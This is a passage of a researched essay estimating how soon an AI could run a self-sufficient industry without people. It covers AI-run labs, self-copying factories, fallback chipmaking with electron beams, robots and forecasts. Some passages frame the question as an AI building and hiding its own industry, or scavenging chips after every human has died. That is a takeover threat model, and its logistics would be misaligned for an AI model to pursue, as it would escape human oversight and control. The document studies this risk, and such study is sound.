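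People still do much of the thinking around the cycle. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviews laboratories run by language models and finds that people set the research goal and choose the tools, and experts must judge whether a procedure makes scientific sense. One example is ChemCrow, a language model connected to 18 chemistry tools, which planned and carried out selected syntheses within a workflow that experts had designed. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a newer system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. It turns a researcher's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot and corrects its own mistakes, but still needs an expert to supervise it. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) calls experimental work without human intervention a "grand challenge".

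People will probably do a smaller share of the planning as language models improve. During the A-Lab's 17-day run, its software already chose the recipes and interpreted the results by itself, though not always correctly. But each of these laboratories can do only the kinds of experiment its builders equipped it for. To do other kinds, an AI would need different equipment and either people or very capable robots to install it.

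### How much faster could a project go?

The effect of faster thinking on a whole project is easy to calculate if thinking and experimenting take turns. Let *p* be the share of the original time spent on experiments. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and experiments become *e* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*s* + *p*/*e*).

Computer scientists use the same formula, which they call Amdahl's law, to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. Suppose a project takes ten years, two of which are spent on experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster does the other eight years' work in about three days, but the project still takes two years. The speed-up is only fivefold, and even infinitely fast thinking would not increase it. If the AI also does the experiments ten times faster, the project takes about 76 days, a speed-up of about 48.

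| Share of time spent on experiments | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if experiments are also 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 503 |
| 5% | 20 | 168 |
| 20% | 5 | 48 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 12.5 |

The share of research time spent waiting on physical processes is close to zero in pure mathematics and very high in a study of ageing that follows people for decades. For a new chipmaking process, this share should also include the time needed to build and install machines, which faster thinking shortens only indirectly.

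A tenfold cut in experiments seems possible in some fields, though the results so far are more modest. The best combination of expert and algorithm at Lam halved the cost of finding a recipe. The A-Lab recorded which pairs of ingredients react and what they form, which for some targets let it rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes without trying them. An AI could also reduce the number of experiments by designing ones that answer several questions at once, or by choosing a project that needs fewer of them.

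It could also run more experiments side by side, as long as none had to wait for another's result. But the A-Lab could not have saved time by shortening the heating. It kept its samples at full temperature for four hours, which was probably too short for many of the materials it failed to make.

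## How small could a self-sufficient industry be?

An AI that cannot substitute calculation for every experiment needs furnaces, instruments and machine tools, and a way to replace them as they wear out. At present, the industry of the whole world makes and replaces this equipment. A smaller industry that could still reproduce itself would be easier for an AI to build, run and hide.

### Von Neumann's constructor

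In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could copy itself. Some people thought the idea was contradictory because the machine would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. Others thought that machines could make only things simpler than themselves, as a car is simpler than the assembly line that makes it.

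Von Neumann's solution was to use the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy, so that it never has to describe itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his first design, a machine that moves around in a "sea" of spare parts and carries a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, throws it back if it is the wrong one, and joins the right ones together. When the new machine is complete, the old one copies the tape into the new machine's blank memory, without following it, and switches the new machine on. With a different tape the same machine would build something else, which is why it is called a universal constructor. Von Neumann later gave a formal proof for an imaginary version on an endless grid of squares, where each square has 29 possible states and reacts only to its four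 neighbours.

Von Neumann's proof removed the logical objection but left out manufacturing. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, point out that he ignored fuel and energy and gave his machine an unlimited supply of parts. A real machine would also have to make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the machines that make those machines.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study tried to design a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. NASA's interest came from a calculation about solar power, recounted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Starting with 100 tonnes of machinery, an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells from lunar material, while one that first made copies of itself would need less than 20 years.

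The design began with a 100-tonne "seed", roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots would pave a disc 120 metres across with melted rock and dig up the surrounding soil. A chemical plant would extract elements from the soil, a second section would cast and cut them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. After a year of unpacking, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy of itself.

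The one-year copying time was a working assumption, which the team called a "strawman", and they chose the mass partly because NASA could launch it. The subsystems added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. The team allowed about three tonnes for making electronics, though every chip factory of the time was far heavier. The vacuum chamber in which ZEISS now tests mirrors for EUV scanners weighs more than the whole seed.

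Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can obtain and shape all the material it contains, energy closure if it can generate all the power it needs in the right form, and information closure if it can control every process without instructions from outside. The seed had energy closure on paper, and people on Earth could have steered it by radio if it lacked information closure. For an AI, information closure would mean having the knowledge, much of it tacit, that people now bring to the work. An AI with all that knowledge would still need matter closure.

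The study did not measure how much of its own matter the lunar factory could supply. It cites earlier studies that put that share at 90% to 96% for space factories that were not designed to copy themselves. The remaining 4% to 10%, which those studies called "vitamin parts", would have to come from Earth. These are light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

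Freitas and Gilbreath calculated how much lunar soil a self-sufficient lunar factory would have to process. If it used the 84 elements that American industry used, in the same proportions, it would need 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. Their own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less would supply over 90% of the material, so most of the soil would be processed to get a few scarce elements. A factory on Earth would have air, water and richer ores, but it would also benefit from a design that used fewer elements.

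They also give a condition for closure in parts. Suppose a factory contains *N* kinds of part, and making each kind requires machines that contain, on average, *m* new kinds. Those new kinds require others in turn, so the total is

*N* × (1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + …).

If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends. If it is less than 1, the total is *N*/(1 − *m*), which is twice *N* when *m* is 0.5 and a hundred times *N* when *m* is 0.99. The world economy makes all its own machines, so the list does end. Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, in *Self-replicating systems*, argue similarly that a finite set of machines can make every machine part, because the number of parts is finite. Neither argument shows how long the list is, and Freitas and Gilbreath write that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. If *m* is close to 1, small design changes could also change the size a lot.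 For example, reducing *m* from 0.99 to 0.98 would halve the number of parts.

NASA never funded the factory. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) describes a later plan that would land as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines would be unable to copy themselves fully, but each generation would make more of its own parts than the last. By the end, the industry could weigh from 156 tonnes, with 60 humanoid robots, to 40,000 tonnes, with 100,000 robots. An AI on Earth could take the same gradual route as long as it could get the parts its machines couldn't yet make.

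### The last four per cent

Closure of 96% sounds nearly complete, but the missing parts add up quickly as a factory grows. A seed of mass *M* with closure *c* needs

imports = (1 − *c*) × *M* × (2ⁿ − 1)

to double *n* times. A 100-tonne seed with 96% closure needs 4 tonnes of imports for its first doubling and 4,092 tonnes for ten. If it starts with a stockpile of 400 tonnes, it can double only six times, to 6,400 tonnes, before it has too few parts left for the next doubling.

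| Closure | Imports for the first doubling (tonnes) | Imports for ten doublings (tonnes) | Doublings from a 400-tonne stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10,230 | 5 |
| 96% | 4 | 4,092 | 6 |
| 99% | 1 | 1,023 | 8 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 102 | 11 |

Cutting the imported share from 4% to 0.1% gains only five more doublings. Unlimited growth requires complete closure or an outside supplier.

Mere survival requires much less. If the factory stayed at 100 tonnes and replaced all its parts every 20 years, it would use 5 tonnes of parts a year and import 0.2 tonnes of that. The same stockpile would last 2,000 years if the parts did not spoil in storage, or 200 years if the imported parts wore out ten times as fast. So an AI with a good store of chips and bearings might keep going for a long time even if it could not multiply, but Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires both.

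The RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that lays down melted plastic, shows why the missing parts are so hard to make. Adrian Bowyer and his colleagues at the University of Bath designed it to print as many of its own parts as possible. By 2010 there were about 4,500 RepRaps and related machines worldwide, although Jones and colleagues could not tell how many came from other RepRaps. The printer made 48% of its own parts by number, excluding nuts, bolts and washers, but only 13% including them. People supplied the other parts, fed in the plastic and assembled the machine.

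Some users replaced the printer's rolling bearings with plain ones, in which one surface slides on another, and this raised the self-made share from 48% to 57%. Redesign can remove a difficult part, but motors and chips are much harder to do without. A motor needs tightly wound insulated wire, which a plastic printer cannot produce, and a chip needs every step from quartz to etched wafer. In *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, Sells (2009) expected that the printer would not be able to make motors, cable, the heating element and some of the electronics until the far future. The RepRap project later put the self-made share at 70% and planned to print electric circuits next, but not the chips on them.

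Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that few owners used the printer to make another one, because a mass-produced printer cost much less. An AI without suppliers could not buy one, so the printer's commercial history is weak evidence of what such an AI could do.

### How many people's knowledge does industry hold?

A small factory would still need the knowledge to make everything in it. The physicist César Hidalgo calls the most knowledge and know-how that one person can hold a "personbyte". A product that takes more than one personbyte needs a team. CFA Institute's *Why Information Grows* describes a similar limit for companies, the "firmbyte", beyond which a firm does better to work with other firms than to develop everything itself. Hidalgo argues in *Why Information Grows* that what an economy can make depends on how well its people form such teams and networks.

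The personbyte is a limit on how much knowledge a human brain can hold, and one AI might hold the knowledge of many specialists. But we cannot infer from Hidalgo's unit how many personbytes a modern economy contains.

In 2010 the science fiction writer Charlie Stross estimated that the smallest population that could maintain current technology was between 100 million and a billion people. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reproduces part of his reasoning. Civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. A niche that needs 500 people has to train about 20 new ones every year, and it needs trainers as well. Stross also doubted that society could solve the problem by simplifying. The crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could carry the tools and skills to maintain it, while an airliner depends on specialists all over the world. He concluded that a self-sufficient colony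 on Mars would have to start with 100 million people.

These are informed guesses, and other people's guesses differ. In *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (Marginal Revolution, 2010), the economist Tyler Cowen thought that a world of a billion people, mostly from the richer countries, would be about 15% poorer than today's. *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (Crooked Timber) suggests that about 600 million would be enough, without claiming that this is the minimum. In *The Tasmania Effect*, Farrell (2010) connected Stross's question with the theory that small, isolated populations lose skills, but noted that the theory seemed to rest more on models than on evidence.

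An AI would not need most of Stross's hundred million people. It has no use for airliners, farms, schools or hospitals, and it can copy a trained specialist instead of training 20 replacements a year in each niche. If every niche had 500 people, a figure Stross gave only as an example, a hundred million people would fill 200,000 niches. An AI could keep one trained copy for each niche and run it when needed. It would still have to learn the work of all 200,000 niches, and copying software would not reduce the number of robots it needed for physical work.

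### Simpler chips

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers arguments like Stross's by arguing that today's supply chains are built for low cost at a large scale, not for simplicity. An AI that did not have to compete on price could accept slow machines and wasteful chips if they needed fewer suppliers. This is right, but how much it helps depends on how slow the machines and how wasteful the chips would be.

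The easiest way to shrink the industry is to give up EUV lithography. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in use from 2015, was a 28-nanometre chip made without it. It could do 92 trillion simple operations a second on 75 watts. Nvidia's far more advanced H100, from 2022, does nearly 2,000 trillion on 700 watts, which makes it over 20 times faster but only about 2.3 times more efficient. Google's chip exchanged data with its memory about a hundred times more slowly, which would badly hamper a large language model, though this was partly because it used cheap memory. The loss in computing power looks bearable, but a 28-nanometre fab still needs immersion scanners, which Chinese firms have only just begun to produce.

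An AI could avoid those too by going back to the mid-1990s, when fabs printed 350-nanometre features with light from mercury lamps. This would cost far more computing power. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to its size and to the square of its voltage. Going from 28 to 350 nanometres, and from 0.9 to 3.3 volts, multiplies the energy by about 170:

(350/28) × (3.3/0.9)² ≈ 168.

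The AI would need nearly 400 times as much electricity as with H100s. A server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, so the same work would take about four megawatts. The circuits would also cover about 150 times the area of the 28-nanometre version. Larger features tolerate larger specks of dust, which helps the yield. The AI would avoid the hardest machines but still need much of the production chain, since even these fabs needed pure silicon crystals, masks, light-sensitive resist and plasma etching.

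Byrnes's own suggestion is electron-beam lithography, which draws the pattern directly onto the wafer with a focused beam of electrons. It can print finer details than EUV and needs neither tin plasma nor ZEISS's mirrors. Its weakness is speed, because the beam has to expose the pattern bit by bit. The time for one layer is

time = dose × area / current,

where the dose is the electric charge that the resist needs per square centimetre. With a dose of 100 microcoulombs, a beam of 10 nanoamperes and a pattern that covers half of a 30-centimetre wafer, one layer takes about 41 days. An EUV scanner takes about 16 seconds, so it would take more than 200,000 such machines to match one scanner. Byrnes accepts this and imagines warehouses of a square kilometre with millions of machines inside.

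An AI that only wanted to replace its own broken processors could manage with far fewer electron-beam machines. A processor of 8 cm² would take about 11 hours a layer, or four weeks for 60 layers, so one machine could write about 13 a year. Suppose the AI has 100,000 processors and loses 9% of them a year, the pessimistic rate from Meta's figures. It would need about 700 machines if every chip worked, or about 1,500 with a yield of 45%. The memory chips beside each processor have several times its area, so the total would probably be in the thousands, which is a large industrial project but not an absurd one. Mask makers already have machines with hundreds of thousands of beams, which are much faster but much more complicated. The AI would also need the rest of the fab for etching, deposition and cleaning.

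### Living on scrap

Byrnes also argues that an AI could put off making chips for a long time. He imagines that every human dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as von Neumann on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots out of scrap. Byrnes notes that students have built crude remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal. Rebuilding a chip industry would take a long while, he says, but the AI could wait, using the chips and parts that humans had left behind.

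One critic answered that the power grid would fail within days and the generators within weeks or months. After Byrnes pointed out that his AI ran on its own solar panels, the critic agreed that the AI could rebuild the supply chains, "albeit painfully and slowly". Solar panels are a good choice because they can work for 30 years with little attention.

The supply of existing parts is also large. Byrnes thinks there are hundreds of millions of usable graphics processors in homes and data centres. If the AI collected 100 million and lost 9% of them every year, it would still have almost 900,000 after 50 years. Processors kept switched off in dry storage would probably last longer. So the AI would have decades to learn chipmaking, about as long as Lee guessed that people would need. It could also study the empty fabs, unless neglect had ruined them.

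The plan depends much more on how much computing power a capable AI needs. A rooftop panel that produces 400 watts in full sun might average 70 watts over day and night, so a one-kilowatt processor needs about 14 panels and some batteries. If one processor can run the AI and steer a few robots, a couple of roofs are enough to start. An AI that needed 10,000 processors would need about 140,000 panels before it could do anything, and two robots could not install those in time. Byrnes thinks human-level intelligence does not need a huge amount of computing power, but he acknowledges that robots which each needed 10,000 processors could run out of scavenged chips before they could make new ones. As of 2026, the largest AI systems need several processors at once to run, which is much closer to his assumption than to 10,000.

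RepRap gives some reason to doubt another objection, which is that each generation of robots made from scrap would be less precise than the last, until none could do the work. Its designers included adjusting screws, and a printed copy worked as well as its parent once someone had set it up with digital callipers. The copy's accuracy came from measurement, as it does in ordinary machine tools. A scavenging AI could find callipers in any workshop, but it would need robots with hands good enough to use them.

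## Which physical jobs can machines do without people?

The dexterity a robot needs depends on its work. An economy that existed only to maintain and enlarge itself would not need waiters, doctors or teachers, and much of the remaining work would be paperwork. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to estimate how much of that remaining work would be manual.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering already take spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. He does not think today's systems are close to that. But machines have long been able to do skilled physical work when someone competent controls them. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and they build underwater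 structures and perform surgery in a similar way. Large AI models are too slow to make the quick corrections that fine movements need, so robot developers now combine slow, general reasoning with a fast controller for the motors.

### Counting the tasks

Binder began with the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He replaced the human workers with the chips and robots that would do their jobs, left everything else about production unchanged, and calculated which industries such an economy would need in order to reproduce itself. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate this economy, while consumer goods and most services nearly disappear. He estimates that it could double in size about once a year.

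He then looked at the occupations in those industries. O*NET, a US government database, breaks each occupation down into activities. Binder weighted each activity by the number of people who do it and classified it by what a machine would need to take it over:

| Kind of work | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Not needed, or possible for a remote worker | Over half |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% |
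| Inspecting and measuring | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | About 16% |
| Manual work outdoors | About 11% |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% |

The last three rows divide the 33% of labour that needs movement and dexterity. Binder calls the division approximate, since factory workers also repair machines and repairers do plenty of routine servicing. The remote work is mostly record-keeping and coordination. An AI with added sensors could provide the perception and control signals that a machine operator supplies. Fixed instruments or a cheap drone could do most of the inspection.

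Other studies have used O*NET to estimate which jobs AI is likely to automate first. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 tasks on factors such as how much tacit knowledge they require and how much data exists to learn from. Maintenance, farming and construction were the least exposed. Gao and Huang (2026) divided work into 15,817 small actions and scored them for automation on a scale from 0 to 1. Physical actions with tools averaged 0.054, compared with 0.499 for planning and design. These scores don't contradict Binder, who assumes that the AI already has human-level ability, but they suggest that it might acquire that ability last for the hands-on third of the work.

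### Factory work

Factories should be the easiest places to automate, because their owners can design them to remove variation. Industry has installed millions of robot arms, many stronger and more precise than human arms. But an arm that cannot see or think has to be programmed for every movement, and fitting it into a production line costs several times as much as the arm. It is therefore only worth the money for tasks that are repeated many times with little variation. An AGI could do the programming itself. It could also tolerate a process that fails once in a thousand attempts, provided it noticed the failure and had an arm free to fix it.

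Factory workers still do the jobs that vary, such as picking parts out of a bin, packing goods of different shapes and handling anything soft. To see whether robots could physically do these jobs, Binder looked at recordings of people controlling simple robot grippers remotely. The grippers could do a wide range of light household and tabletop tasks. Few of the recordings show tools or hard pushing, but a factory can bolt the tool directly to a robot arm. Machines already drive screws and detect a crossed thread from the resistance, though a person usually feeds them the parts.

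Robots are also getting better at handling objects without an operator. In 2025 Benjie Holson, who had worked on Google's robotics project for eight years, published a list of manipulation tasks that he thought current robots could not do. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then published a harder list, which no robot had completed when Binder wrote.

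Binder concedes that wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect the parts of a car or a machine, are still a problem for automation. Cables have no fixed shape, and almost every harness is different. Machines can cut, strip and splice the wires, but none can route a whole harness. Robots contain many cables, so this problem matters for an economy that builds them.

Some factories already run with nobody inside. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has a plant where robots build other robots and can run unattended for up to 30 days. People still supply and maintain the plant. Chip fabs are also highly automated. Vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed pods of wafers between machines, which load the wafers automatically. TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people. Many do research or office work, but others install, adjust and repair the machines, and Binder finds these jobs among the hardest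 to automate.

### Construction and repair

Heavy machinery already does much of the work on an industrial building site. People still lay and join buried pipes, tie reinforcing steel, and catch and bolt the beams that a crane lowers. Binder thinks machines could do these jobs because the pieces are large and the movements coarse. He imagines, for example, a boom lift with robot arms in place of the basket. Nobody sells a general-purpose construction robot, but until now no controller has been capable enough to run one. Binder says he has not assessed the difficulty of each task, so this part of his argument is an engineer's hunch, though a reasonable one.

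Repair is harder because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. Much of the skill is in working out what has gone wrong, which an AGI could do, but it would then need a body that could reach the fault. The best evidence of what robot bodies can do comes from humanoids controlled by people. When The Wall Street Journal tested NEO, a household robot from 1X, an operator in a virtual-reality headset used it to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle and fold laundry. The robot was slow and clumsy but could do the tasks, though the test didn't show what its software could do because a person was in control. Binder found no demonstrations of humanoids digging or using power tools. He attributes this to their being built for homes, where safety matters more than strength.

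He expects the most trouble from work that a person does by feel, such as plugging in a connector behind a flange or undoing a bolt inside a cabinet. Today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. Designers could avoid many of these jobs by building equipment in modules, so that a robot could pull out a broken one and take it to a workbench. This helps with new equipment, but an AI that inherited human power stations and fabs would have to keep the old equipment running until it had built replacements.

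Binder guesses that if everything had to be automated today, engineers would fail to automate a few per cent of tasks. He doesn't think this would hold back growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, he points out, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people released from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This is a good argument while people are available, but in Cotra's test they are all dead, so nobody could do the remaining task, which might be keeping a cooling pump running. American job statistics also give little weight to rare trades abroad, such as making mirrors for EUV scanners.

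### Does a robot need a human sense of touch?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, is much less optimistic about hands. He argues that no robot hand has shown much general dexterity, and that today's humanoids will not learn it by their makers' current methods. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which robot makers do not try to reproduce. Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, took Brooks to mean that engineers lack the sensors to record the signals a hand relies on. If so, more video of people at work would not help much, because video does not show how hard a hand is pressing.

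Binder agrees that robot hands are far inferior to human ones but thinks this hardly matters. People whose fingertips have been numbed become clumsy but can still pick up a full glass. Amputees farm, weld and do construction work with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Binder suggests trying everyday tasks with mittens on or with closed fists. Most are still possible, though slow. Collier mentioned another reply, that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers as well as cameras.

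The hook is a persuasive example, but it doesn't entirely lack feeling, because the wearer can sense some of the load through the cable and shoulder harness. The wearer also has a human brain, so the example supports Binder only if an AGI is as good as people at working around a hand's limitations. Most of his examples also involve things a person can see. He and Brooks come closest to agreeing about work that people do by touch alone, which Binder also expects to take longest to automate.

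A shortage of training data does seem to be holding robots back. Coefficient Giving, Binder's employer, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that developers train the largest robot-manipulation models with only about 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields, which suggests that data is scarcer than computing power. More robots at work would produce more data, but if Brooks is right, they would need better skin first.

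### Humanoid robots in 2026

Makers are shipping humanoid robots much faster than a year ago. The market-research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). The third-quarter figure roughly equals the number installed in all of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

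Most of these robots don't do industrial work. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that over 22,000 were shipped in the first half of the year. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and producing training data, and another 19% to jobs such as guiding visitors. About 4,000 went to manufacturing (13%) and warehousing (5%). Growth in the third quarter came mainly from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while the factory and warehouse projects were still mostly trials. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a different breakdown, with about 19,100 robots shipped in the first half and over 70% of them for "industrial and commercial" uses. That category may include many of the shop and theme-park robots.

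Prices of humanoid robots have fallen quickly. The average price of humanoids from Unitree, one of the two largest makers, fell by about 70% between 2023 and 2025, according to Aichi Prefecture in Japan. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500. Across the industry, revenue in 2025 was about $440 million on about 18,000 humanoids, or roughly $24,000 each, according to the market researcher IDC, as reported by CGTN (2026).

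Company targets are much higher than the results. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). It had shipped about 14,000 by the end of September, judging by Counterpoint's figures. AgiBot says its first factory workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies one to two weeks. If so, it has already cut much of the engineering cost that limits ordinary robot arms, at least for repeat installations.

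Tesla began building its Optimus robot on a high-volume line in California in October 2026. The company gave no production figure or price, and the first robots will collect training data before they do productive work, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). A month earlier, Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026) relayed a report that Tesla was making several hundred a week, but that the hands were breaking and the software could not handle unfamiliar tasks. Musk has since put customer deliveries at late 2027 and named hands, durability and AI as the obstacles, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands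 still a problem* (2026).

Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes without human control. In China, the robot maker Galbot has moved a pharmacy project from trials to daily use, and AgiBot's robots load machines and do some assembly for electronics and car-parts firms. Good figures on how long a humanoid works before it needs repair are hard to find, and shipment counts don't show how much of the work the robots do without a remote operator.

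### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra attributes this mainly to poor software. If she is right, a software breakthrough would make useful both the existing robots and those being built by then. She expects companies to automate physical and intellectual work in parallel, and AI to become much more intelligent in general. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines. For these reasons, she puts the odds of self-sufficient AI within ten years at better than even.

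Lee's median estimate for it is fifty years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. He has reported on robots for years, and they have taken longer than he expected. Six years before the conversation, he saw Starship's delivery robots taking lunch to people at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of situations ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the last 1% would take.

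Lee has doubts about robots' bodies as well as their brains. He wants them to have better hands, use little energy, rarely break and be cheap to repair. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable robots in use. Until then, he thinks most firms will do better with a simple machine that does 90% of a job and a person who carries the parts to it.

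Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed the robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs follow predictable curves but said that repairs might not. His example was a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out.

How much breakdowns matter depends on who does the repairs. If every 100 hours of robot work, including repair work, created 10 hours of repairs, a fleet that could repair itself would spend a tenth of its time on repairs, which would be manageable. At 50 hours it would spend half its time on them, and at 100 it could do nothing else. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could tolerate weekly breakdowns. A large fleet would also need many new elbow motors, and if robots could not fit them, a person would have to fix each breakdown.

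Extrapolating from humanoid robot shipments supports Cotra, if today's humanoids count as the start of the trend. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, with growth of nearly 95% a year. If that rate continued, makers would ship over five million a year by 2034 and 100 million a year by 2038. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, and this growth would supply them within her ten years. Lee's 100 million would take slightly longer, but far less than fifty years. Lee can reply that today's humanoids, such as those that greet visitors at theme parks, are not early versions of robots that can repair power stations.

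*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) attempts a more systematic forecast. Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, listed 21 technologies that AI systems would need to survive without people, from self-repair to resource acquisition, and had language models rate how hard each would be to achieve. He concluded that AI would probably need more than a century to become self-sustaining without human help, and much less with it. The models' estimates are weak evidence, though. The difficulty ratings rose as human help decreased in four of five runs, but fell in the fifth, the second of two with Google's Gemini, where survival was rated easiest for AIs alone in space. Yamakawa also warns against trusting the predictions too much.

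Cotra and Lee agree on much of what would change their minds. Cotra wants to see graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids factories are making. She would push her forecast back if general-purpose robots got no better over the next few years at coping with small changes to their surroundings. Lee will watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and above all what they cost to buy and repair. He said that if their numbers rose rapidly, it would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs to suit clumsy hands. He accepts much of Binder's argument about hands. By his own test, the near-quadrupling of shipments in the first half of 2026 is evidence against his view, though the reports of broken hands support it.

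Lee and Cotra differ over specialised machines. Lee thinks people will keep an essential role if robotics advances quickly but few humanoids appear, since somebody will still have to unload the self-driving truck. Cotra would count any automation, humanoid or not, that takes over more of the work of making chips and power. She wants someone to map that work in detail, starting with how much of the work in TSMC's fabs is already automated. Coefficient Giving says almost nobody is applying robotics research to the study of self-sufficiency, and it is offering to fund people who will.

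## How fast could an automated economy copy itself?

Robots that could repair power stations could also help build them, and build more robots. Some researchers expect this to lead to an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical growth accelerates. An AI that wanted its own industry might need people only briefly if such an economy doubled in a year, but it would need human industry for a very long time if doubling took fifty years.

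### Two industries that supply each other

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis, the method behind the tables that Binder used to count manual tasks. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy described by such tables can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, worked out how to calculate it.

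Imagine an economy with only two industries, machinery and electricity. Machine makers need $1 of installed machinery and use $0.20 of electricity for every $1 of machinery they produce in a year. Power companies need $3 of installed machinery for every $1 of electricity they produce a year. A tenth of all machinery wears out each year, and robots do the work for free.

To produce $100 of machinery a year, the machine makers need $100 of machines and $20 of electricity. Producing that electricity takes another $60 of machines, or $3 for each $1 of electricity a year, so the economy has $160 of machines in total. Of the $100 of new machinery, $16 replaces what wore out and $84 is left for expansion. The economy can therefore grow by 84/160, or 52.5%, a year and double about every 1.3 years (ln 2 / 0.525). If power companies needed $8 of machines for each $1 of electricity instead of $3, the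 growth rate would fall to 28%.

For any number of industries, the same balance is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists what each industry produces in a year. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the inputs that an industry uses up, *B* the buildings and equipment it needs installed, and *D* how much of these wears out in a year. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of *g* for which the equation has a solution with every output positive. That solution gives the mix of industries that can grow at this rate.

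### What the American tables give

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026, revised May 2026) does this calculation for 398 American industries. It uses the 2017 input-output tables and official figures on each industry's buildings and equipment, and it includes public roads, water systems and power plants, which private industry depends on. In total, the industries need about $34 trillion of capital.

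Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work, that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017, and that there is no foreign trade. He includes the cost of the robots and servers that replace human workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and, because it works day and night, replaces about four people. A server with eight AI processors costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 people. The figure of 130 depends on how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, for which plausible estimates span a factor of ten thousand.

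He then adds other costs one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, and each row includes the costs in the rows above it:

| What Binder includes | Plants run as they do now | Day and night, with normal stops | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
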